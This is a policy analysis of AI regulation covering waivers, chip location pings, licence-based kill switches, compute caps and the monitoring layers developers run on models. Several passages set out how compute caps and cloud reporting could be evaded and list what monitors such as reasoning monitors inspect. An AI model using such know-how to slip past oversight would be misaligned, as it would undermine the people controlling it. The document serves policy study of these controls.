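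ARI is this strict because it believes a company allowed to define safety for itself faces no real standard. Developers could answer that the regulator may be wrong about what is possible. The blueprint allows the technical rules to loosen as safety science improves, but never the margin of safety. It seems to have no provision for a standard that proves unachievable, whereas EPA could postpone its soot limit when the diesel filter wasn't ready. A procedure for correcting mistaken standards would make the blueprint easier to defend, and it would not have to let each developer excuse itself.

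### Waivers without proof of infeasibility

Senator Ted Cruz's *SANDBOX Act* (2025), a U.S. Senate bill, would let an AI company apply to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy for a waiver of almost any federal agency's rule. The company would have to explain why it needs the waiver and why the benefits outweigh the risks. It would not have to show that compliance was impossible, or even unusually expensive.

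The agency that made the rule would normally have 90 days to decide whether to waive it. If it missed the deadline, the Office's director would presume that it didn't object. If the agency refused, the company could appeal to the director, who could also propose waivers. Each waiver would last two years and could be renewed up to four times, for a maximum of ten years.

The bill's definition of risk is a problem for advanced AI. The bill defines a health and safety risk as one "likely to cause" injury, death or a substantial effect on health. A 1 percent chance of a catastrophe is not likely in the ordinary sense, so an agency might have trouble counting it as a health and safety risk.

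The Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Unveils AI Policy Framework to Strengthen American AI Leadership* says Cruz's bill would give developers space to test products without outdated or inflexible rules. That is a fair aim where a regulation assumes, for example, that a human performs every step of a task. Critics say the bill would leave consumers exposed, but Lawfare points out that its waivers couldn't override federal statutes or state laws, or take away consumers' existing rights to sue.

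Those limits would offer less protection if Congress left safety standards to regulation, because the SANDBOX Act covers even rules that a statute requires an agency to make. If Congress passed both the SANDBOX Act and the FRONTIER Act as written, a developer could apparently seek a waiver of Commerce's minimum requirements for safety frameworks, though not of the duties in the statute itself. A developer that would lose an argument about feasibility could then seek a waiver on innovation grounds.

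### The clauses compared

The last column includes any opening for a redefinition objection.

| Clause | Who decides | Measure | Exception or opening |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, Article 9(5) | Provider first, then usually a national authority | Design changes as far as technically feasible, and acceptable remaining risk | Risks that nobody can reasonably mitigate; intended purpose matters |
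| EU AI Act, Article 50(2) | Provider first, then a national authority or the AI Office | A mark as robust as is technically feasible, considering cost and the state of the art | Standard editing and minor alterations |
| EU bans on abusive imagery | Provider first, then a national authority or the AI Office | Reasonable and adequate safeguards | None if the material is the intended purpose; openness affects later corrections |
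| EU code, safety chapter | Developer first, then the AI Office | The developer's criteria for acceptable risk | No general excuse; release strategy affects which safeguards are suitable |
| California SB 942 | A court, if a public lawyer sues | Disclosures as permanent as is technically feasible | Products with only films, games and similar material not created by users |
| SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 | Mainly the developer | The developer's own published framework | Little need for one, since the developer can revise its promises |
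| FRONTIER Act, regular assessment | A licensed verifier | Anticipated benefits outweigh catastrophic risk | Loss of usefulness counts on the benefit side |
| FRONTIER Act, emergency order | Secretary of Commerce, subject to court review | Imminent catastrophic risk | None for lack of a fix; modified models normally covered |
| ARI's blueprint | Federal regulator | Minimum standards that may exceed proven practice | None for infeasibility |
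| SANDBOX Act | The agency, or the White House science office on appeal | Benefits outweigh listed risks | A waiver of up to ten years, with no need to prove infeasibility |

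## Interlocks and location checks in AI chips

The Chip Security Act would let the Commerce Department require only techniques that are already "feasible and appropriate" on the day the bill becomes law. Whether location checks qualify depends on how they work and how much a regulator expects from them.

### Finding a chip by timing its reply

GPS is a poor way to find an AI chip. Its signals often can't get through the walls of a data centre, and someone can fake them, as AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains. Most proposals measure how quickly the chip answers a signal instead. This is a ping-based check, and it works roughly as follows:

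1. A "landmark", meaning a server at a known location, sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key that its maker stored in it, and sends back the result. The number is new each time, so nobody can record an old reply and reuse it.
3. The landmark checks the signature, which identifies the chip, and measures how long the reply took.
4. It converts that time into the greatest possible distance to the chip.
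5. Other landmarks repeat the check, and the regulator compares the results with the chip's approved location.

A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond. In a 10-millisecond round trip it can travel 2,000 km, so the chip can be at most 1,000 km from the landmark. The chip is usually closer, because cables rarely run straight and network equipment adds delay. A smuggler can delay the reply to make the chip look farther away, but can't make a signal in fibre travel faster. Radio signals in air travel at almost 300 km per millisecond, so a regulator worried about a fast radio link would have to allow for a distance of up to 1,500 km.

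Suppose a chip is supposed to be in Malaysia and a landmark in Kuala Lumpur gets its reply in 10 milliseconds. The chip must be within 1,000 km, so it could be in Singapore or southern Thailand but not on the Chinese mainland, which is about 2,000 km away. A 25-millisecond reply would raise the limit to 2,500 km, so the regulator could no longer rule out China, even if the chip had never moved and the network was just slow. Sites near a border need much faster replies. A data centre 100 km from a forbidden country would have to reply within 1 millisecond.

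### What the check leaves out, and what it costs

A chip that is switched off, in storage or cut off from the internet doesn't reply, and a regulator can't tell the reason from the missing reply alone. If a regulator tracked a million chips and 1 percent didn't reply on a given day, it would have 10,000 missing replies to explain, probably almost all with innocent causes. The checks are also vulnerable to physical tampering. A signed reply proves only that somebody has the chip's key, so someone who extracted the key could fake the replies.

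A genuine reply to a location check doesn't show who is using the chip, either. Some Chinese companies rent computing power from data centres abroad, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. Congress is considering a separate bill about such rentals. A location check also can't stop a smuggled chip from running.

In September 2026 CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, weighed these limits against the benefits in *Tracking AI Chips*. It compared pings with physical inspections, other ways of locating chips, inventory software, and inspections by video or mail, judging each on verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability. It found that the best combination was a central ping system, with physical inspections to investigate leads. Pings were also more cost-effective than inspections and would scale better as companies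 installed more chips.

CSET concluded that location checks were possible at a "feasible but non-trivial cost". The checks would generate leads for investigators and make smuggling more expensive, but CSET thought their shortcomings had received too little attention in the debate. It recommended letting companies try different methods before the Commerce Department decided whether to mandate any of them. It also wanted a certified third party to run the servers used for the checks, to avoid conflicts of interest.

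*Location Verification for AI Chips*, published by the think tank IAPS in 2024, gave an earlier, lower estimate of less than $1 million to set up a software-only system and maintain it for several years. Spread over 100,000 chips, that is under $10 a chip. Even ten times that amount would be small beside the price of an advanced AI chip, typically tens of thousands of dollars. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) puts federal spending under the bill at $12 million through 2031, if Congress appropriates the money. That estimate doesn't show what chip makers would pay to comply, but nothing in these figures suggests that cost alone would make the checks unreasonable.

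### Licences that a chip has to renew

A licence-based interlock would stop or slow a chip that lacked current authorisation. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes designs that work roughly as follows. The maker builds a small circuit into the chip that can recognise the licensing authority's signature. The chip generates a random number, and the authority signs a licence containing it, so that nobody can reuse an old licence. The circuit checks the signature and grants the chip an allowance, which runs down as the chip works. If the allowance reaches zero before the next licence arrives, the circuit blocks something the chip needs to run. An allowance measured in computation could also help enforce a compute cap.

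One design, by the researcher James Petrie, would spread thousands of these circuits across a chip so that disabling one would achieve little. Each circuit would need about 40,000 transistors, so ten thousand circuits would use about 400 million, or half a percent of the 80 billion in Nvidia's H100. Ansari thinks 40,000 may be too few once the circuits include protection against physical attack. A milder proposal would cut a chip's performance to 1 percent of normal when its licence expired. Intel already sells a similar product, which unlocks features on its processors.

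Ansari sorts 20 mechanisms by readiness. "Currently deployable" means that working prototypes or products exist, and "near-term" means that a mechanism needs engineering but no fundamental research. One that "requires R&D" is plausible but has no working prototype, and a "speculative" one is only a concept. The ratings that matter most here are these:

| Mechanism | Readiness in April 2026 |
| --- | --- |
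| Physical inspection | Currently deployable |
| Location check in software | Near-term |
| Location check in hardware that strongly resists tampering | Requires R&D |
| Remote check of a chip's identity and licence, built on existing commercial security features | Near-term |
| The same check, secure against a hostile state that has the chip | Requires R&D |
| Built-in off-switch | Requires R&D |
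| Remote disablement | Requires R&D, and speculative politically |

These are one author's judgments from published work, and Ansari acknowledges that chip makers may have made more progress in private. The table helps explain why people can disagree about whether "chip security" is feasible, since they may have different mechanisms or attackers in mind. A licence check might deter a company that wanted to avoid paperwork but fail against a government laboratory.

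### The dispute over the Chip Security Act

Eight House members from both parties introduced the bill on 15 May 2025, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). Its sponsors claimed the technology already existed. One of them, Representative Bill Foster, a former particle physicist who had designed chips, had told Reuters that much of the tracking technology was already built into Nvidia's products. Independent experts interviewed by the agency agreed.

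In December 2025 Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres. According to Infobae, Nvidia confirmed that the tool could show which country a chip was in but did not confirm whether this would help against smuggling.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42–0 on 26 March 2026, according to The Lobby's *Chip Security Act*. That month the Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, called the required mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

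Foster gave a very different account to MIT Technology Review, in an article that Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) dates to 12 November. He said Nvidia's representatives had never put anything in writing, but in technical discussions their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this". Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm this, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster sponsors the bill and was describing private conversations, so his account is weak evidence by itself.

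Nvidia was by then under political pressure for another reason. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned over his relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a customer accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China. He returned 11 days later.

The Korea Times' *Nvidia adds AI chip tracking, security chiefs ahead of Huang's hearings* (2026) reports that on 30 November Nvidia made Fleet Intelligence compulsory for AI cloud providers outside the United States that rent out its chips, although CBS News says the requirement covers only some of these providers. Nvidia would also inspect customers' sites after delivery. CSET recommended a similar combination of remote checks and inspections, but under this plan Nvidia would be policing its own customers. Nvidia has not disclosed any penalties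 for those who refuse, according to TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities*.

The bill was not yet law on 3 December 2026. Senators had put a companion version into their draft of the annual defence bill, according to Mondaq's *Navigating GPU Export Controls And AI Use Restrictions In Data Center Operations*, but Congress had not passed a final text of the defence bill. That day the chair of the Senate Banking Committee signalled his support for the chip measures (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), the head of one advocacy group put the odds of at least a couple of the chip proposals passing at up to 65 percent.

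### What the bill's wording would let companies argue

The original U.S. House text of the *Chip Security Act* (2025) gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require that chips be "outfitted with" location-verification mechanisms before export. A July 2025 House draft changed "outfitted with" to "secured by" and allowed a year. The committee's March 2026 version also counted periodic on-site audits as a security mechanism. The industry's complaint that on-chip mechanisms are infeasible therefore fits the original text better than the version the committee approved.

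Companies could still object if Commerce chose pings, but it is unclear how much choice they would have over the method. Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, which supports the bill, says that companies would choose their own method and that Commerce could add a second one. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman 2026), by a critic who admits to having no legal experience, reads the March text as leaving the choice to Commerce. It also points out that "periodic" audits need not be surprise visits, so a smuggler might have time to prepare for one.

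A 28 June amendment in the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) kept the phrase "feasible and appropriate on such date of enactment". Read literally, this excludes any technique that becomes feasible after enactment, even if companies could use it by the deadline a year later. The rule would therefore not force companies to develop new technology, as the car emissions limits of the 1970s did. But a company that has already imposed a tracking tool on its customers when the bill becomes law would have little room to argue that such a tool is infeasible.

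The amendment also requires mechanisms that enable "reliable verification" of whether someone has diverted a chip. CSET expects pings to produce leads, not proof. A company could therefore accept that pings work and still argue that they aren't reliable enough for this standard. Commerce would do better to define in advance how many unresponsive chips and false alarms it will tolerate.

### Whether location checks are available

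In 2024 ping-based checks were little more than a proposal, so they would not have counted as "available" under the best available control technology (BACT) test. According to Heritage, they have since been demonstrated on Nvidia's H100 chips. In April 2026 Ansari still thought the software version needed engineering work, so the industry's word "untested" was defensible when it objected a month earlier. That word is much harder to defend now that Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 chips.

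Alphabet, Google's parent company, may have had something similar for longer. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*, two people told Reuters that Alphabet tracks its own AI chips across its data centres to protect them from theft. That would help show that the technology exists. But Alphabet owns those chips and wants their reported locations to be correct, while an exported chip may belong to someone who wants its reported location to be wrong. A method that works for Alphabet may therefore not be applicable, in BACT terms, to exported chips.

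Another objection, made in Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, is that tracking every chip in real time isn't feasible. Companies install chips inside servers, often in complicated facilities that outsiders can't easily see into. The objection is a good argument against requiring the exact position of every chip at every moment, but a weaker one against an occasional check on whether a chip could be in China.

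Different sites can also use different methods. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes systems that regularly confirm they are still near one another, so that a smuggler would have to move the whole group. A company with an offline data centre could use this method or accept an inspector. Objections that a check is infeasible are therefore best made about particular sites, with evidence of what failed there. They should lead to a different check instead of an exemption.

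### The case against a kill switch

Nvidia's case against kill switches, which starts with ownership, is much stronger than the industry's case against location checks. Someone who buys a chip expects to decide when it runs. If a government or manufacturer can stop it, the owner depends on that outsider's goodwill and competence. A hospital that had done nothing wrong could lose the use of its computers because a licensing office made a mistake.

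The company has also argued that a built-in switch would help hackers, because one weakness could affect every chip that has it. Its post cites the Clipper chip, a 1990s encryption device with built-in access for the American government, in which researchers found serious flaws. A company can often fix a software bug with an update, but it may have to replace a chip if the flaw is in the hardware. Licences could also make every chip that relies on them stop at once, for example if they lasted a week and the authority's servers were down for eight days.

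Foreign buyers have another reason to refuse such chips. Ansari describes the main objection to remote disablement as political, because it would give whoever controlled it power over other countries' computing. Foreign buyers may also be able to get chips from other suppliers. In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman argues against the Chip Security Act and two other export-control bills. He recalls voting in 1998 to treat commercial satellites as munitions under American export rules, after which foreign manufacturers responded by selling satellites without American parts. He also notes that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier. His argument applies more strongly to a kill switch, since the Chip Security Act would locate chips without disabling them.

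Only the first of these arguments is a redefinition objection. The risk of hacking and the loss of sales are harms that a regulator should weigh against the benefits of a switch, as a permitting authority weighs a control's side effects. These harms may well be decisive, but they depend on how well the switch is designed and who controls it, so they don't show that every possible interlock would turn a chip into something else.

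The ownership argument does well under the test from the *Prairie State* coal plant case, which is whether a design has reasons behind it other than avoiding the rule, because customers wanted control of their computers long before anyone proposed chip licences. But Nvidia's own conduct weakens a broad version of the argument. The H100 already checks that its basic software carries an authorised signature, so its owner never had complete control, and Nvidia now makes some customers run its tracking tool. Both measures are much milder than a kill switch, since the signature check protects customers from malicious software and the tracking tool only reports. This suggests that the fundamental change comes when an outsider can stop a working chip against its owner's wishes.

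The Chip Security Act does not cross that line. It excludes kill switches, and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund says this exclusion also covers geofencing, which would turn a failed location check into an interlock by stopping a chip from working outside an approved area. Foster's planned licensing bill would cross the line, because an advanced chip would have to verify its licence before connecting. Disclosing the licence at sale would address Nvidia's complaint about secret controls, and requiring several governments to agree before anyone disabled a chip would reduce the danger of abuse, but the owner still would not have the final say over whether the chip works.

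### When the mechanism still needs research

Ansari warns legislators not to mandate mechanisms that still need research. Such mandates can't be enforced, and they damage the regulator's credibility. Ansari would have governments fund the research instead.

That advice suits a bill with a one-year deadline, but it goes too far as a general rule. A court upheld EPA's 1980 diesel soot limit although nobody had perfected the filter, because EPA had identified the remaining steps and allowed years for them. A licensing law could do the same for new chips and allow the deadline to be postponed if the research went badly. Without a mandate, chip makers have little commercial reason to finish a product that many of their customers don't want.

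If research funding begins only after years of debate, it could also produce a working interlock too late to require it. Ansari cites estimates that leading chip firms would need 18 months to 4 years to develop such mechanisms, and that another 4 years would pass before enough of the new chips were in use. If work began in January 2027, that would take until between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Such a mandate is practical because advanced chip making is concentrated in a few companies, and Ansari expects that concentration to erode by some point between about 2032 and 2036.

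A longer deadline would address only the infeasibility objection. An owner who objects to someone else having the power to stop a chip will object just as much in 2034, however well the interlock works by then.

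## Caps on computing power

A legislature could cap computing power without waiting for any new chip, because developers know roughly how much computing a training run will use before they start it. But most of the numbers now in AI law are thresholds for extra duties. The European Union's AI Act normally applies its systemic-risk duties to general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. California's SB 53 uses 10²⁶ to define a frontier model, according to CounselStack's copy of the definition. A developer that passes either threshold takes on more duties but can continue to 10²⁷, which a cap set at the same level would prohibit.

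### Counting the operations

Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume the training run achieves 35 percent of that maximum, a figure engineers call utilisation. Together the chips perform 100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.35, or 3.5 × 10¹⁹, operations a second. They would reach 10²⁵ operations in a little over three days and 10²⁶ in about 2.9 million seconds, or 33 days.

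A regulator can check this figure against the model's size and training data. For a standard language model, a common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) in the training data. A model with 500 billion parameters trained on 30 trillion tokens therefore needs about 9 × 10²⁵ operations. If the developer's chip records imply three times that, the developer should be able to explain the difference.

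Deciding which operations belong to a model is harder. SB 53 counts later fine-tuning as well as the original training run, so a developer can't stay under the threshold by doing most of the training after the official run. But a developer could use 9 × 10²⁵ operations to train one model, have it write training data, and use another 9 × 10²⁵ to train a second model on that data. Each run is below the threshold of 10²⁶, though the second model has benefited from nearly twice that many operations. Counting everything that contributed to a model would go too far, since it would include years of other people's research. A workable rule might count the operations used to train the models from which a new one directly descends and the models that wrote its training data.

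### Whether anyone can call a cap infeasible

A developer can always comply with a cap on computing power by stopping before it reaches the limit. Technical infeasibility is therefore a weaker objection to a cap than to a chip interlock, which has yet to be invented. The developer's better argument is that nobody can tell whether its rivals have stopped too. Ansari found that European, American and British policy all relied on developers' self-reported computing figures, with no independent way to verify them.

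Ansari describes a proposal for cloud companies to add up each customer's chip-hours and issue warnings at set fractions of a threshold. A developer could avoid these warnings by splitting a large run. If it spread the 33-day run equally over four cloud companies, each would see only 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations, too few to trigger a warning set at half the cap. A regulator that combined the companies' reports could detect the split run, but not if the developer used its own chips or a cloud company in a country that did not cooperate.

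Software can also help recognise AI training from a computer's power use and network traffic. Ansari cites classifiers that identified training with 95 percent accuracy, though nobody had systematically tested them against people trying to fool them. Even without deception, if 1 in 100 large computing jobs were AI training, and a classifier mislabelled 5 percent of training jobs and 5 percent of other jobs, about five in six alerts would be false.

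Electricity use is harder to disguise. If each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, 100,000 chips draw 140 megawatts and use about 3.4 million kilowatt-hours a day. According to Ansari, training BLOOM, an earlier language model, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day. An inspector would notice a 140-megawatt site but would still have to determine whether its chips were training a model or simulating the climate.

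These methods work better for a high cap than a low one. Reaching 10²⁴ operations in 33 days takes only 1,000 chips and 1.4 megawatts, which many ordinary data centres could supply. A lower cap may prevent more of the dangerous training, but it also makes cheating easier to hide. Meters inside the chips would give better evidence, but Ansari thinks they still need research.

The infeasibility objection has some force against a regulator that promises to catch every violation, but it does little to excuse a developer that trained a model above the cap, since the developer knew how many chips it was using.

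### Why a fixed cap becomes looser

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing. If training efficiency triples each year, then after two years a cap of 10²⁶ operations would allow developers to achieve what takes 9 × 10²⁶ operations now. To keep the cap's original effect, the legislature would have to lower it to about 1.1 × 10²⁵.

Tripling is only a rough estimate. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), studied models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that the computing needed for a given performance halved about every eight months. Their 95 percent confidence interval ran from about 5 to 14 months. This makes a large difference to a cap:

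| Time for the necessary computing to halve | Efficiency gain in one year | Effective computing under a fixed cap after two years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 14 months | 1.8 times | 3.3 times |
| 8 months | 2.8 times | 8 times |
| 5 months | 5.3 times | 28 times |

A newer paper, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025), attributes most of the efficiency gains it could explain to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The transformer's advantage over the previous design grows as models get larger, and efficiency improved much more slowly for small models. Because a cap keeps developers from scaling up, it might loosen more slowly than the table suggests. But we can't infer from either paper how quickly efficiency will improve once AI systems do more of the research.

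Fixed thresholds have the opposite problem, because they soon cover models that are no longer near the frontier. According to Ansari, the computing power used to train the most advanced models has doubled about every six months. Ansari cites a recommendation to raise the EU's threshold to 10²⁶ for this reason. If a law used one number both to define the frontier and to cap training, a regulator would have reasons both to raise it and to lower it.

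### Limits on running a model

A training cap does not limit how much a developer runs the finished model, and models often do better on difficult problems when they use more computing power on each one. A legislature could also cap this use, but it would have to choose carefully what to count.

Running a standard model takes roughly two operations per parameter for each token it produces. For the model with 500 billion parameters, a 1,000-token answer takes about 10¹⁵ operations. A service that gave a billion such answers a day would use 10²⁴ operations daily and reach 10²⁶ in 100 days. A cap on total use would therefore restrict ordinary uses such as homework help, while a small group could use the same model to plan a cyberattack and stay far below the cap.

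A cap on the computing power used for each task would be better targeted, because it would restrict long, independent work by AI agents. Users could avoid the cap by splitting a job into smaller tasks, so the developer would also have to add up each customer's use. A company that hosts its model would have little basis for calling this infeasible, since it already measures use for billing. It could not measure use of copies of an open-weight model that other people run.

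### Limits on using AI to develop AI

California may try to limit the use of AI to design AI. On 16 November 2026, its Government Operations Agency published *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, a report commissioned by Governor Gavin Newsom. Its recommendations include letting the government set such limits and making developers disclose how much computing they use to automate AI development, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The recommendations need legislation to take effect, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. State legislators can introduce bills from 7 December.

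The worry is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then do the same. Random Lengths News describes the recommendation as a power to cap the "development and use" of recursive self-improvement, which it defines as a model designing its own successor without human input. That definition would be far too narrow for a legal limit, because a developer could avoid the limit by having an employee approve each step, even if the employee understood little of it.

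Counting computing power instead raises a different problem. Suppose an AI agent uses 10²⁰ operations to think of an experiment, and the experiment itself uses 10²⁴. If only the agent's reasoning counts, a developer could automate nearly all its research and use little of its allowance. If the experiment counts too, the cap will also cover a human researcher who asked a chatbot for an idea and then spent a week testing it. The legislature could count only experiments that an agent starts before a person reviews the plan, but companies would then argue about what qualifies as a proper review.

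If the state imposed a precise cap before settling these questions, developers could reasonably object, much as car makers did to the crash-test dummy. Disclosure is a sensible first step, since regulators would learn from it what developers can measure. The reports would need a common definition of what to count, or two companies doing the same work could publish very different totals.

### Whether a smaller model is a different product

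The redefinition objection is stronger against a training cap than against any filter or monitoring system. A developer planning a 10²⁷ run chose that scale because it expected a more capable model, and it probably had customers in mind. If the law limits the run to 10²⁶, the developer has to build a model with a tenth of the computing power. Its reasons for choosing the larger scale had nothing to do with avoiding regulation, so the choice would probably survive the hard look that permitting authorities give a power plant's stated purpose.

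The best available control technology (BACT) test also supports the developer here. Permitting authorities have not ordinarily used it to require a company to build a smaller plant. If a utility needs 1,500 megawatts, a 150-megawatt plant with the same boiler design serves a different purpose.

A developer's customers want a capable model, and few of them care how many operations were used to train it. If training efficiency triples each year, then in two years a developer could match today's run of 9 × 10²⁶ operations while staying under a cap of 10²⁶, so the cap would delay the product rather than forbid it. The delay could be longer, because researchers find many of those efficiencies by running large experiments, which a cap may also restrict.

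The BACT doctrine limits what an authority can demand when it reviews a single plant, but it does not stop a legislature from capping the total. In 1990 Congress put a permanent ceiling of about 9 million tons a year on sulphur dioxide from American power plants and let them trade the right to emit it. A plant's owner could not avoid the cap by arguing that size was part of the plant's design. Congress could likewise cap the computing power used in training directly, and a developer would have to argue before the vote that scale was part of its model's design.

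Companies also accept limits on quantity when they gain something in return. Many kinds of plant need the strict federal air permit only if they could emit at least 250 tons of a pollutant a year. A plant that would emit 300 tons by running all 8,760 hours of the year can avoid the permit by accepting an enforceable limit of 7,000 hours, which lowers its potential emissions to about 240 tons. EPA's rules treat such a limit as part of the plant's design, which weakens the argument that operating limits are never part of a design.

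An inspector has to be able to check the limit. In a 1987 case about plants owned by the wood-panel maker Louisiana-Pacific, a federal court in Colorado held that limits on hours or production could count towards keeping a plant under the threshold, but a blanket promise to emit less than a certain tonnage could not. An AI developer that wanted to stay under a threshold could similarly accept a limit on chip-hours. At 35 percent utilisation, 10²⁶ operations take about 79 million chip-hours on the chips described earlier. A cautious regulator might assume full utilisation and allow only 28 million, unless the developer could show that its chips ran more slowly.

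### The Sanders bill and a proposed treaty

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which includes a temporary cap that its sponsors call a pause. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the House version generally defines an advanced AI system as one trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, a threshold that a new Secretary of Artificial Intelligence would adjust each year. Nobody could train, modify or fine-tune such a system, or release one that was not already in use, until the Secretary's department was fully staffed and had written safety rules.

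The bill would halt development at the same computing threshold at which the EU requires developers to manage risk. Its ban on modification also looks too broad. Unless the final text made an exception, it would stop a developer from retraining a released model to refuse dangerous requests.

Besides the temporary pause, the bill would permanently ban artificial superintelligence. Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines this partly as AI that matches or exceeds human abilities "across a broad range of domains or tasks". The definition also covers systems able to plan and carry out "the disempowerment of humanity". TRT Haber's *ABD'de süper yapay zekaya 20 yıl hapis önerisi* reports that ControlAI, a group that campaigns for restrictions on AI, praised the idea of defining superintelligence by its ability to overpower the government, because legislators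 would not have to predict how it would work.

The bill would also ban systems with "precursor" abilities. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists deceiving humans and modifying their own functions among these abilities, and TRT Haber adds automating or greatly speeding up AI research. A developer can count operations before it starts training, but may not learn what a model can do until afterwards. It could therefore fairly say that it does not know how to guarantee compliance with this ban, especially since deception is a matter of degree. Individuals who recklessly violated certain provisions could face up to 20 years in prison, so the department would need to define these abilities and publish tests for them before it prosecuted anyone.

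The bill was still in committee in early November, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* reports that Sanders plans to revive it when the new Congress meets in January. In March, he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had proposed a blunter bill that would stop the "construction or upgrading" of new AI data centres until Congress passed comprehensive AI legislation, according to Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*. That moratorium would be easier to enforce than a cap on training, because inspectors can see a building site. But a company that already had 100,000 chips could use them to train a model with 10²⁶ operations in 33 days.

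The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants governments to prevent superintelligence, published a draft international agreement in November 2025 that would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a lower limit than either American bill or the EU threshold. The 100,000 chips would reach that limit in about eight hours. A coalition led by the United States and China would enforce the agreement by tracking chips and checking how they are used. A secret run above the limit could use so few chips that governments would have to track nearly all chips.

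### The case against caps

The most common objection is that foreign developers would keep training larger models. President Trump has described AI as a race the United States is winning against China, and Casar acknowledged to reporters that some in the industry oppose a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement. The concern is reasonable, because if an American company had to stop at 10²⁵ while a foreign rival used 10²⁶, the American company would need about two years of efficiency gains to match that model, assuming efficiency tripled each year. By then the rival would probably have trained a better one.

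That argument is strongest if the danger comes from losing the race, for example because a hostile government gets better cyberweapons. It is much weaker if the danger is that nobody can control the most advanced systems, since an American company could then cause the disaster by building them first. Sanders and Casar are mainly worried about control. Their bill would direct the government to seek international agreements, but the domestic pause would not have to wait for one.

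Caps would also deprive the public of some benefits. ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank, argued in response to the bill that more capable AI could speed up medical research, improve productivity and lower prices. Some of that progress would continue, because people could keep using existing models and building specialised ones. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, needed only a tiny fraction of 10²⁵ operations to train. But researchers who rely on general-purpose models would have to wait for better ones, and some patients would get treatments later. A cap is worth these losses only if the larger models are quite dangerous, and the number of operations is an imperfect guide to that, since a small model trained on virus data may be more dangerous than a large one trained to translate novels.

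Critics of a temporary cap can also argue that it could lead to a risky jump in computing power when it ends. If companies kept buying chips during a two-year pause, and the largest possible run continued to double every six months, runs could be 16 times as large when the pause ended. If efficiency also rose ninefold, effective computing could jump 144-fold. Companies would probably buy fewer chips if they couldn't use them for large runs, so the jump should be smaller. The regulator could also raise the cap in steps, which would give it time to test each new generation of models.

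Existing companies might benefit from a cap. The Sanders bill's pause would keep unreleased advanced systems off the market but would apparently leave released ones in use. A newcomer could not train a competing system, however careful it was, while the companies that had moved fastest kept their customers. Congress could reduce this advantage by applying the new safety rules to released models too, but withdrawing a product that millions of people already used would be much harder than blocking an unreleased one.

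## Monitoring layers

A monitoring layer checks what people ask a model and what the model then does, whereas a cap limits the model's size. The leading developers already run monitoring layers on their own services, so they can't credibly call monitoring in general infeasible. They have better arguments against the cost of particular layers, and against one layer that works only if they build their models in a certain way.

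### What each layer inspects

A classifier, in this context, is a model trained to sort text into harmful and harmless. Developers can place classifiers and other monitors at several points:

| Layer | What it inspects | What it depends on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Input classifier | The user's request, before the model answers | Access to the request |
| Output classifier | The answer, as the model produces it | Access to the answer |
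| Exchange classifier | The answer together with the request | Access to both |
| Activation probe | The numbers inside the model while it works | Access to the model's internals |
| Reasoning monitor | The steps a model writes out before it answers or acts | A model that reasons in readable text |
| Action log | An agent's commands, file changes and messages | Tools whose use the developer can record |

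An output classifier can stop an answer partway through because it scores the text piece by piece. An action log prevents harm only if software checks each command before it runs. Otherwise, the log mainly helps investigators afterwards.

OpenAI released its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, in September 2026 and added monitoring to all external use in which the model operates tools. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that this came "with significant compute cost" but gives no figure, so the best public numbers are those for classifiers.

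### The falling price of classifiers

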